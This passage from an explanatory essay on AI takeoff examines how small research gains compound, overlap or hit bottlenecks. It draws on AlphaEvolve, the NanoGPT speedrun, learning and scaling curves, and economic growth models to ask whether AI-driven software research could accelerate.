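| 5% | 14 | 14 days | 14 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 1.7 | 41 hours | 7 weeks | 1.7 years |

Yudkowsky used the pile mainly to argue that a small change can have a huge effect near a threshold. With k at 0.9994 the reaction dies away, and with k at 1.0006 it grows until someone stops it. The pile has two weaknesses as a model of AI. *Why AI may not foom* objects that it doesn't show how long an AI's rounds of self-improvement would take. The pile also compounded at a steady rate. The number of neutrons grew, but k depended on the uranium, the graphite and the control rods, which the neutrons didn't rearrange. An AI that got better at improving itself would in effect be raising its own k, which could make progress accelerate.

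How long a round of AI development takes depends on what is being improved. A new generation of models usually takes months, whereas an agent can test a change to a small model's training code in minutes. Small gains can exceed a large one if they come often enough, since 1 percent a month compounds to 12.7 percent a year.

Small gains take many trials to confirm, though, which limits how short a round can be. Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks from advanced AI, consulted a chess programmer about this. Confirming that a new version is 1 percent better takes more than 10,000 games against the old one, or about a day on a home computer. Turchin's example of a successful test is a score of 5,050 to 4,950. That score is weak evidence, because two equally good programs that never drew would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in three. Halving the size of the gain roughly quadruples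 the number of games needed to detect it.

### Gains that multiply, overlap or run into a slow step

Gains multiply when each acts on the full output of the others. Suppose a laboratory gets 10 percent more chips for its money, runs them 10 percent faster, keeps them busy for 10 percent more hours, gets 10 percent more learning from each calculation, and wastes fewer runs, so that 10 percent more of them are useful. Together, the five gains give 1.1^5, or about 1.61, times as much useful training, whereas adding them would give 1.5.

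Small gains overlap when they remove the same waste. Say a training run takes 100 hours, and for 20 of those hours the chips sit idle, waiting for data. One engineer loads the data in advance, which saves all 20 hours. Another compresses the data, which would have saved 10 hours on its own. The combined speedup is 1.25, not the 1.39 you get by multiplying the two speedups, because the first change already removed all the idle time.

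A single slow part can also limit the whole, as the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out. Under Amdahl's law, if a part that takes up a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. *Why AI may not foom* applies this to the programmers' tools at Engelbart's laboratory. If a programmer spends 5 percent of the working day looking through code, a perfect tool for this makes the programmer only about 5 percent faster.

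The same reasoning applies to AI that writes code for researchers. An imaginary 100-day project might have 60 days of coding and 40 days of running experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 70 days and is 1.43 times as fast. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days, a speedup of 2.17. No coding tool can take the speedup past 2.5, because the other 40 days remain. Even if coding speed compounds at 10 percent a year indefinitely, the whole project's yearly gain in speed still shrinks, from 5.8 percent in the first year to 3.7 percent in the tenth and 0.8 percent in the thirtieth.

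Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they often change it. When coding becomes faster, a laboratory can do more of it, for example by building simulations that rule out bad experiments before they use any expensive chips. That shortens the 40 days too. So the ceiling is firm only if the laboratory keeps its procedure fixed.

Small gains in compilers, the programs that turn written code into instructions for a chip, added up over decades. *Why AI may not foom* cites an analysis of compiler research from about 1970 to 2001. Better compilers made typical programs run 3.3 times faster if they worked mainly with whole numbers and 8.1 times faster if they worked mainly with decimals, or about 4 and 7 percent a year. Hardware improved far more over the same period. The essay argues that this is because a compiler has to handle a huge variety of programs, so few changes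 help all of them, whereas smaller transistors improved everything that ran on them.

### Turchin's thirty levels

Turchin argued that modest gains could multiply into an extremely capable AI without any recursive self-improvement. He divided the possible improvements into six levels, with about thirty sublevels in total: hardware, learning, code, goals, the number of copies running and outside resources. He accepted that returns diminish at each sublevel and assumed only a doubling from each. If the doublings are independent, the total improvement is 2^30, or more than a billionfold. As evidence, he cited computer chess, where adding processors and making each one faster both bring diminishing returns, but their effects multiply when combined.

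The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, as a few variations show.

| Assumption | Combined gain |
|---|---|
| 30 independent doublings | about 1.07 billion |
| 15 independent doublings, because half the list overlaps | about 33,000 |
| 30 independent gains of 10 percent | 17 |
| 30 doublings that speed up only 95 percent of the work | just under 20 |

Some items on the list clearly overlap. More copies need more chips, and more chips need more money, so "copies", "hardware" and "resources" partly describe the same gain. Turchin treated changes to an AI's goals mostly as a source of failure, and it isn't clear why they should double anything. He also called his estimates for the individual levels guesses.

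The chess example does support the weaker claim that a system's total gain can be large even if every part has diminishing returns, because a developer can switch from a nearly exhausted part to one with more room to improve. But takeoff is about the rate of improvement, and a large total can build up slowly. Thirty doublings, at one every three years, would take 90 years, with growth constant at 26 percent a year.

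### Small gains in real AI development

Google's AlphaEvolve is a good test of how much a gain in one part improves the whole, because Google measured both. In this system, two Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and a database stores promising versions for the models to build on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the kernel, the small program that carries out that operation on a chip, 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

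By Amdahl's law, those two figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5 percent of training time, so even cutting that to zero would have made training less than 6 percent faster. AlphaEvolve also made one version of FlashAttention, another important kernel, up to 32.5 percent faster, but for the same reason a whole model would speed up by less. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines continuously recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, but that saving doesn't grow by another 0.7 percent each year.

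AlphaEvolve's gains added up within a search. The results were clearly worse when its developers made the models start from the original program every time instead of building on earlier successes. The gains also carried over to large models, since Google measured the savings in its own production systems. But each gain did much less to help produce the next one. Gemini helped to speed up its own training, but a 1 percent saving ends a 100-day run only one day sooner. The developers called the gains moderate and said that the feedback took months. The savings in engineers' time may matter more, because the system cut the work of tuning a kernel from weeks to days. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that the company regularly uses the system in designing its next AI chips. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing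 a computer's fast memory, which had previously taken people months. It gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so we can't tell whether the 1 percent saving has grown.

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a much longer series of gains that stack. It is a public contest to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it predicts unseen text to a fixed standard. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The average record made training about 4.6 percent faster. If those gains had added instead of compounding, the total speedup would have been about 4.5-fold. The rules guarantee some of this stacking, because an idea has to work alongside the earlier changes to set a record. The list also leaves out ideas that failed.

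METR also sorted the records by how original the ideas were. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ones. This seems to support Hanson's view that progress comes mainly from many small improvements, although the two kinds of ideas are hard to separate. The third record introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training, and several later records came from small refinements that depended on it.

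The gains shrank as they accumulated. The first 20 records cut the time to about three minutes, at an average of roughly 14 percent each. The next 57 averaged about 1.3 percent. The record stayed near three minutes for about half a year, then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account, lists sixteen changes behind that fall, none of which saved more than an estimated four seconds.

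Each record did make the next one easier in one respect, because new ideas became much quicker to test. A contestant could do 32 full training runs in a day when each took 45 minutes, and about 1,000 when each took 1.43 minutes. The average gain per record still fell, either because good ideas became scarcer faster than tests became quicker, or because the contestants' own thinking had become the slow step.

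Some of the speedrun's ideas have carried over to larger models, but others probably won't. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two very large Chinese models, adopted Muon. But the contributor also found that training was faster with 56 or 72 of a certain kind of adjustable number than with 64. The suspected reason is how the chips read memory, and there is little reason to expect the same trick to help a model thousands of times larger.

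AI agents have begun to set speedrun records too. METR found four by April 2026, each with a human co-contributor. It rated the ideas as shallow to moderate, but saw no clear difference from recent human entries. In June, Wang (2026) reported that a system from the AI company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a gain of 3 percent. Agents don't always build on their successes without prompting. The company Prime Intellect ran coding agents on a version of the contest. Its staff had to explain that the aim was to keep improving from each new record, not just to beat the original target, even though this instruction had been in the agents' files from the start. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work.

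In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, tested whether improvements found on a small model carry over to a larger one. He used a program called autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, checks the result and tries again, about 100 times a night. Karpathy ran it for two days on a 12-layer model from nanochat, his simple chatbot project. The agent found about 20 changes that helped. Karpathy reported that they all worked in combination and carried over to a 24-layer model.

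Karpathy measured the "time to GPT-2", which his *Leaderboard* document defines as the time eight H100 chips need to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. The changes cut this time by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is about 0.6 percent per change, roughly ten times the gain per generation in Fermi's pile. The software company Apidog lists a second round that cut the time by another 8 percent, to 1.65 hours. Just before the first round, a single human decision to switch to a different training dataset had cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, more than both rounds combined.

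Autoresearch's gains added up, and they carried over to a model twice as deep, although a 24-layer model is still tiny by commercial standards. Improving nanochat did not make the agent that found the gains any better at research, because the agent ran on a separate, far more capable model.

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which more than a thousand agents at a time wrote kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip. On 209 benchmark problems, the finished kernels were 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline. On one problem, the best series of revisions took the kernel from 6.25 to 27.36 times the baseline speed over 270 steps, an average gain of about 0.5 percent per step. In 76 of those steps the kernel got no faster or became slower, so a search that kept only immediate improvements would have missed that route.

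Between 73 and 85 percent of the improvement in the benchmark's score came in the first 15 percent of the running time. The score exaggerates the slowdown somewhat, because it flattens as a kernel approaches the limits of the chip. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the kernels throughout, so the model doing the searching never improved. According to Qu and colleagues, the search was held back by how quickly the system could make reliable measurements. One repair to the software around the agents raised the number of kernels tested per hour 3.6-fold.

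## Reading the steep early part of a learning curve

The Amazon agents made most of their progress in the first 15 percent of the running time, and the NanoGPT contestants made their biggest cuts in the first 20 records. Most learners improve fastest near the start. This pattern suggests an argument for takeoff: a young AI system is on the steep part of its learning curve, so its first improvements to itself should come fast.

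A learning curve is steep at the start partly because, as Hanson says, the easiest and most valuable changes come first, and partly because a poor performer has more to fix. Early doublings of experience also take fewer attempts, and on many learning curves each doubling brings the same percentage gain. A beginner doubles their experience with a second attempt, but someone with 1,000 attempts needs another 1,000.

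For the same reasons, a seed AI on an ordinary learning curve should improve quickly at first and then more slowly. A forecast therefore depends on how soon and how far the curve flattens, which differs between people, factories and neural networks.

### People practising a task

Psychologists have timed people at repetitive tasks for about a century. In the opening chapter of *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (Anderson, 1981), Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that practice of all kinds follows a power law:

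T = B × N^(−α)

T is the time a person takes on trial N, B is the time for the first trial, and α sets how quickly the time falls. The curve becomes a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten. The pattern apparently first appeared in a 1926 study of people tracing mazes that they could see only in a mirror.

Suppose the first trial takes 100 seconds and α is 0.3. The second trial takes 81 seconds, the tenth 50, the hundredth 25 and the thousandth about 13. The nine trials after the first cut the time per trial by 50 seconds, the next 90 by 25, and the next 900 by only 12.5. The learner keeps improving, but each halving of the time takes ten times as many trials as the last.

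The main alternative to the power law is an exponential curve, T = a + b × e^(−rN), where a is the fastest time the person will ever reach. Each trial removes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so the learner gets close to the limit fairly soon and then almost stops improving. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort re-examined 17 sets of practice data in 2000 and found that the exponential curve fitted most individuals better. Earlier researchers had averaged many people's results, which can turn a group of exponential curves into something like a power law. Everyone's progress improves the average at first, but later only the slow learners are still improving, which stretches out the tail of the averaged curve.

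The choice between the two curves can greatly change a forecast. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, fitted both to one person's times for a complex sequence of key presses. The exponential curve predicted that the person would eventually take 1.71 seconds, while the power law predicted an implausibly fast 0.11 seconds.

Evans and colleagues also found that the beginning is often not the steepest part. In 13 of the 17 data sets, the best description included a slow start before rapid learning. They saw sharper jumps in an eighteenth set, where people did arithmetic with letters, such as checking that F + 9 = O. A beginner counts through the alphabet, then starts to remember the answer, and the time drops suddenly. So slow progress at first doesn't show that a learner is close to its limit, because it may be about to find a better method.

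Human practice is only a loose guide to a seed AI, since a person who gets faster at pressing keys doesn't get better at learning. But psychologists disagreed for decades about the basic shape of the learning curve, even with thousands of trials under controlled conditions.

### Factories and the hidden cost of steady gains

In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright described a similar pattern in manufacturing. Under what people now call Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. As a formula, it is

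cost = A × X^(−b)

where A is the cost of the first unit and X is cumulative production. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of a US government guide to estimating costs, associates Wright with a version that uses the average cost of all units so far. If the first 10 units cost $100 each on average and the average falls by 10 percent per doubling, the first 20 will average $90.

Boeing's production of the B-17 bomber in the Second World War shows how large the effect can be. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, the five aircraft that the Seattle plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944, the average was 15,316. Labour per aircraft fell by about 28 percent for each doubling of cumulative output.

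It is less clear that learning caused the fall. Monthly output rose from five aircraft to a peak of 362 over the same period, and a larger factory can divide up work in more ways. Mishina notes that most statistical studies can hardly separate experience from scale because the two rise together. The end of the programme suggests that scale may have mattered. As Boeing cut production, labour per aircraft rose again, to 21,357 hours in December 1944. Wright's formula can't account for this increase, because cumulative output never falls. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

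Wright's law still makes good forecasts. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They repeatedly fitted several formulas to the data up to a past date and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a much simpler rule, a generalised form of Moore's law in which costs fall by a constant percentage every year, however much is produced. The cost of beer fit this kind of trend as closely as the cost of computers did, though it fell more slowly.

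Nagy and colleagues found that both rules worked because production usually grew exponentially. Under one rule, each further percentage gain takes more production than the last. When output doubles at regular intervals, those gains still arrive steadily over time, as the other rule predicts.

Suppose a product's unit cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, which makes b about 0.322. If cumulative output doubles every two years, each year's unit cost is 0.8^(1/2), or 0.894, times the previous year's, a fall of 10.6 percent. If the factory instead makes the same number of units each year, cumulative output doubles in the second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four.

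| Year | Fall in cost if cumulative output doubles every two years | Fall in cost if yearly output is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 10.6% | 1.6% |

Both columns come from the same learning curve. The factory had to keep raising output to maintain its rate of progress, but a forecaster who saw only the first column might conclude that improvements were not getting harder to find. If yearly output stopped growing after a long run of such doublings, cost would fall by 7.9 percent in the first year without growth, 4.0 percent in the fifth and 2.5 percent in the tenth, compared with 10.6 percent a year before.

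*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) showed that when experience grows at a constant rate, no amount of data can distinguish Wright's law from a steady yearly trend. Industries where production grows unevenly give the best evidence for telling the two apart, but production of the 51 products and technologies in the paper's data mostly grew smoothly. The paper also cites research in which costs kept falling exponentially although experience, measured by yearly patents, didn't grow exponentially. So a steady trend doesn't prove that there are underlying diminishing returns, but we have to check how the inputs were changing before we extend it.

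This check matters more for AI than for most technologies because AI's inputs have grown so fast. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI increased one kind of training computation more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. When inputs grow that fast, performance could improve smoothly from year to year even with steeply diminishing returns.

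### Neural networks

For a neural network, the usual horizontal axis is the computing power that goes into training it. The vertical axis is usually loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. A typical scaling law has the form

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is computing power, L∞ is a floor that the loss never goes below, and α sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, credits Kaplan and colleagues with the first systematic study of these curves for language models, in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues followed in 2022 with a version that has separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of text, and changed how laboratories divide their computing budgets between the two.

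These curves are flat compared with Wright's. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys earlier work and finds exponents of about 0.05 in nearly all studies that leave out the floor. With that exponent, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by only 11 percent, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

Including a floor changes the exponent a lot. In one fit from the same survey, α is 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one. Without the floor, halving the loss takes 31,000 times the computing power. With it, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 320 times. The formula with the floor is steeper, but it is also the only one that limits how far the loss can fall. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that researchers who omit the floor can easily understate the exponent more than twofold.

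New training runs still produce curves of this kind. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), ordinary language models followed approximate power laws across the computing budgets tested. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer a reason for the slope when text is the scarce input. They measured how quickly the connection between two words fades with distance, and how much easier the next word becomes to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. Those two properties were enough to predict the exponents of real training runs on two collections of text. If this holds for larger models, part of the difficulty lies in the data rather than in the researchers' skill, and a seed AI learning from the same text would have a learning curve with the same slope, though it might avoid this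 by finding a different source of data.

Cumulative production, the input in Wright's law, rises as long as the factory is open, but the input in a scaling law, C, is the computing power for a single training run. A laboratory that uses the same amount every year therefore stays at the same point on the curve and can progress only through better methods or data. With an exponent of 0.05, quadrupling computing power every year would lower the loss by 6.7 percent a year, and that yearly reduction would stop in the first year without an increase.

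After this first stage of training, laboratories use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring how performance rises with computing power at this stage. The share of problems that a model solves can't go above 100 percent, so they used an S-shaped curve:

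gain so far = total possible gain × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000.

The early part of the run was the least useful for fitting the curve, and leaving out roughly the first 1,500 hours made the fits more stable. The ceiling also depended on details that have little to do with how much the model has practised. For example, storing the numbers in the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling on one set of mathematics problems from 52 to 61 percent.

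In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied where such gains come from by comparing a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 rather than 3.24, and relied more on those that worked. It often solved more problems than the original model on the first attempt, but fewer when each had 1,024 attempts. Much of its early improvement therefore seems to come from using existing abilities more reliably, which a model can learn quickly but only once. The evidence is mixed, though, since 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised success both on the first attempt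 and over 1,024 attempts.

### The same early data, different futures

Exponential curves, power curves and S-curves can be almost impossible to tell apart at first, like the fading, steady and accelerating systems. Let t be the number of years since the first measurement. An example of an exponential curve is 10 × 1.3^t, which grows by 30 percent a year forever. The power curve 10 × (1 + t/10)^3 also grows without limit, but by a percentage that shrinks each year. The S-curve 100 / (1 + 9e^(−0.31t)) levels off at 100.

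| Year | Exponential | Power | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| 8 | 82 | 58 | 57 |
| 10 | 138 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | 1,901 | 270 | 98 |

For the first four years, the curves stay within about 4 percent of each other, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI ability. By year 20, the highest is 19 times the lowest. An accelerating curve such as 10 / (1 − t/20)^4.6 stays within 7 percent of the others over the same four years, although it goes to infinity at year 20.

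By year 6, the exponential curve is about 16 percent above the S-curve, so a careful forecaster could probably rule one of them out. But the power curve and the S-curve are still only about 2 percent apart in year 8, when the S-curve is already past its midpoint and adding less each year. A forecaster still couldn't tell at that point whether the data followed a curve with a ceiling.

Adding more adjustable constants to the formula doesn't solve the problem. Nagy and colleagues tested a formula that combined experience with a yearly trend. It fit past data well, but the errors in its forecasts were so large and erratic that they dropped it from their comparison.

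Even if we know the right kind of curve, a short record leaves a lot of uncertainty about its slope. For a steady yearly trend with random shocks, Lafond and colleagues give the expected squared error of a forecast as proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having estimated the slope wrongly. With five yearly changes and a 20-year forecast, the terms are 20 and 80, so the uncertain slope contributes four times as much as all the future shocks together. With 20 yearly changes, each term is 20.

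Learning curves can still be useful. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted both power laws and exponential curves to its loss data, and the power law's squared error was at least five times smaller in nearly every case. In both studies, researchers could vary model size, data or computing power widely while keeping the training method fixed. But a forecaster studying a new kind of AI has only a few years of data, and the methods, budgets and tests all changed during those years.

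Predictions about reinforcement learning need more caution. Cheng and colleagues showed mathematically that an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computing power can both approximate the same stretch of training. The two differ most later in training, since only the S-curve levels off by itself. In experiments, the reliability of the predictions varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

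### Steep on one scale and flat on another

The shape of a curve also depends on the scale of its horizontal axis. With B equal to 1 and half the total gain at 10,000 hours of chip time, the S-shaped formula for reinforcement learning gives 1 percent of the total gain after 100 hours, 9 percent after 1,000, 50 percent after 10,000, 91 percent after 100,000 and 99 percent after a million. If each step along the axis multiplies the hours by ten, these points form a clear S, with a slow start and a steep middle.

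On an ordinary axis, where each step adds the same number of hours, the slow start disappears. The first 1,000 hours bring 9.1 percent of the total gain, the second 7.6 percent and the tenth 2.6 percent, so the curve is steepest at the beginning. When someone says that a system "has just reached the steep part", the apparent speed-up may come from the choice of axis.

The vertical axis matters as much, as it did with chess ratings. A model might get 90 percent of the steps in a research task right, the next version 99 percent, and the one after that 99.9 percent. A graph of accuracy would show a gain of 9 points and then less than 1, so progress would seem to have almost stopped, while a graph of errors would show each new version making a tenth as many as the last.

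For AI research, how long a task the model can finish may matter more than how accurate it is on each step. If a task has 100 steps and a single error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent accuracy per step it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The model therefore becomes useful for long tasks just where its accuracy curve looks flat. But a rapid rise in the success rate may come from a small gain in accuracy per step, and once success is near 100 percent, further gains in accuracy add little to tasks of that length.

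A forecaster should therefore settle on a measure, such as useful research per dollar, before looking at the shape of its curve.

### New methods start new curves

A learning curve usually describes one method. When a better method replaces it, progress can speed up again after the old curve has flattened, as it did for the people who stopped counting letters and started remembering the answers.

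Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes how the transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design for language models. The LSTM reads text one word at a time, while the transformer can look at many words at once. In small experiments, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing power to match a transformer trained with 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 calculations. The transformer's curve was both lower and steeper, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run.

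A small experiment can therefore make a new method look much worse than it is, but it can also make one look better. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement learning methods looked better with little computing power but fell behind with a lot, because their performance levelled off at a lower level. A seed AI that tested its ideas only in small, short experiments might find a series of quick improvements and miss the methods that would improve it more in the long run.

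Many long trends continue because new methods replace old ones. If each new method takes over as the last one flattens, the field can improve steadily even though each method's curve has a ceiling. Forecasters who predict the end of progress from one flattening curve are therefore often wrong. But extending the overall trend assumes that people will keep finding new methods in time, which past discoveries don't guarantee.

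Growing inputs can also make a few discoveries look like many. According to Epoch AI, most of the measured efficiency gain between the LSTM and modern transformers came from two changes, the switch to the transformer and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Both matter more in larger training runs, so the measured gain grew as laboratories bought more computing power, even in years when nobody invented anything comparable. The evidence is limited because the experiments used at most about 10^18 calculations and the estimate extends their results to 10^23. If the estimate is right, an AI working with a fixed supply of chips couldn't expect progress at the historical rate, and estimates of software progress that ignore this would overstate what research alone can do.

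### Where a seed AI would start

A new seed AI would come from an established field. Its designers would already have used the ideas they found easiest, so the AI would begin with what was left. The argument that a young system must be on the steep part of its learning curve leaves out this earlier work, because it treats the system's age as its experience.

Suppose each doubling of total research effort cuts the computing power needed for a given result by 20 percent, and people have already put in 1,000 units of effort. If an AI adds 10 units on the same curve, it cuts the computing power needed by only 0.3 percent. If it finds a new method that has had only 10 units of effort so far, adding 10 more cuts the computing power needed by 20 percent. How quickly the AI's first improvements come depends much more on which of these learning curves it is on than on how recently it was switched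 on.

We still have good reason to expect some quick gains. A new AI system has a lot of code that nobody has had time to tune, and it may have abilities that it uses unreliably. GPT-6 Astra made this kind of gain when it improved a small model's mathematics. Such gains are real and can be large. They show that the system had room to improve, but we can't infer from them how much room remains.

Progress after the burst is more informative. If the AI gets stuck until people supply a new design or more chips, the early steepness came from easy gains on one curve. If it repeatedly finds new methods by itself, and each brings as large a gain as the last for the same effort and computing power, the flattening of any single curve matters much less.

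An AI that does research can also move along its own learning curve faster as it improves, because a better AI researcher can increase the amount of research by itself. A factory's output, by contrast, grows because customers want more of the product, and computing budgets grow because investors supply the money. If research effort grows fast enough, yearly progress can speed up even though each additional unit of effort yields less.

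## When gains make further gains come faster

Whether research effort grows fast enough depends on how much extra effort speeds up discovery and how quickly discoveries get harder to make. A standard equation from the economics of growth, which goes back to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, combines the two:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the software level, or how much an AI system achieves with a fixed amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is research effort, the effective amount of human and AI work going into better software. λ, the returns to effort, is the percentage by which progress speeds up when effort rises by 1 percent. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. β, the strength of diminishing returns, is how quickly further percentage gains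 become harder to find as A rises.

The equation gives the absolute increase in A. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about 29 percent. A laboratory can prevent this by adding researchers. A 1 percent rise in A lowers the growth rate by β percent, and a 1 percent rise in effort, E, raises it by λ percent, so the growth rate stays constant if A grows λ/β times as fast as E. This ratio is r, the returns to software research. It applies to human research as well as AI research, so forecasters can estimate it before AI takes over the work.

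### The condition for acceleration

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips do twice as much research, so E grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives

growth rate ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, r is 1 and gains compound steadily. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, with generations of equal length, is the steady case.

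The condition doesn't depend on the size of each gain. If every gain has size g, each one takes (1+g)^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. Each row of the table describes a single process, measured in steps of three different sizes.

| λ−β | Time for each 1% gain, compared with the last | Time for each 10% gain | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 87.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
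| −0.2 | 100.2% | 101.9% | 114.9% |

If each doubling comes faster than the last, so does each 1 percent gain. But the difference in time between one small gain and the next is too small for any laboratory to detect. The software needs 36 gains of 10 percent, which make it about 31 times as good, before the next gain takes half as long as the first in the top row and twice as long in the bottom row.

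In the top row, all the gains together take only about 53 times as long as the first, so the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. No real system can do that, so before then something must lower λ, raise β or break the link between better software and more research.

Hanson's list of ideas worth 10 percent each is the same model in discrete steps, with λ equal to 1. In the three invented cases, β is about 0.51, 1 and 1.47.

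The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference λ−β determines how sharply. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is 1.25, and the software must improve 32-fold before gains come twice as fast. If λ is 0.25 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.25, but the software must improve about a million-fold.

Eth and Davidson (2025) give an example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that measures progress in research papers. It starts with one AI researcher, and each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Each time the software's efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling needs 2 papers, so it takes 2 months. If the second needs 6 papers and the third 18, they take 3 and 4.5 months. If they need 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates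 only in the second, because the papers needed per doubling grow more slowly than the number of AI researchers.

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) proposes a related test for recursive self-improvement, in which each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. This test agrees with the condition on r if work is measured in computing, but not if it is measured in papers. In Eth and Davidson's accelerating case, the second doubling takes more papers than the first but only three-quarters as much computing, because each paper now takes half as much computing to produce. On a fixed stock of chips, less computing per doubling also means less time.

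When r is below 1, progress slows over time, but it can still be fast. At an r of 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last. The first five doublings, which make the software 32 times as good, would take roughly ten times as long as the first. If the first were very quick, the rise could still look like a takeoff to people living through it.

### How further loops change the threshold

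In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) drop the derivation's assumption that research effort rises exactly in proportion to the software level. They draw AI development as a diagram in which each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. If software is the only thing that accumulates, growth accelerates when the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

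The simplest model Cunningham and colleagues consider is Jones's, in which people do all the research and the only loop runs from existing software to the discovery of better software. In the notation used here, the loop's strength is 1−β, which is above 1 only if β is negative, meaning that each percentage gain makes the next one easier. They report that the strength is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI algorithms also find this loop too weak on its own to accelerate progress. Existing knowledge helps people make discoveries, but steady growth still requires more and more researchers.

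The next model adds what the economists call the core loop, in which better software makes AI more capable and more capable AI finds better software. The combined strength of the old loop and the core loop must still exceed 1. If β is 0.6, the old loop's strength is 1−β = 0.4, so the core loop's must be more than 0.6. If research effort rises in proportion to the software level, the core loop's strength is λ, and the condition 1−β+λ > 1 simplifies to λ > β.

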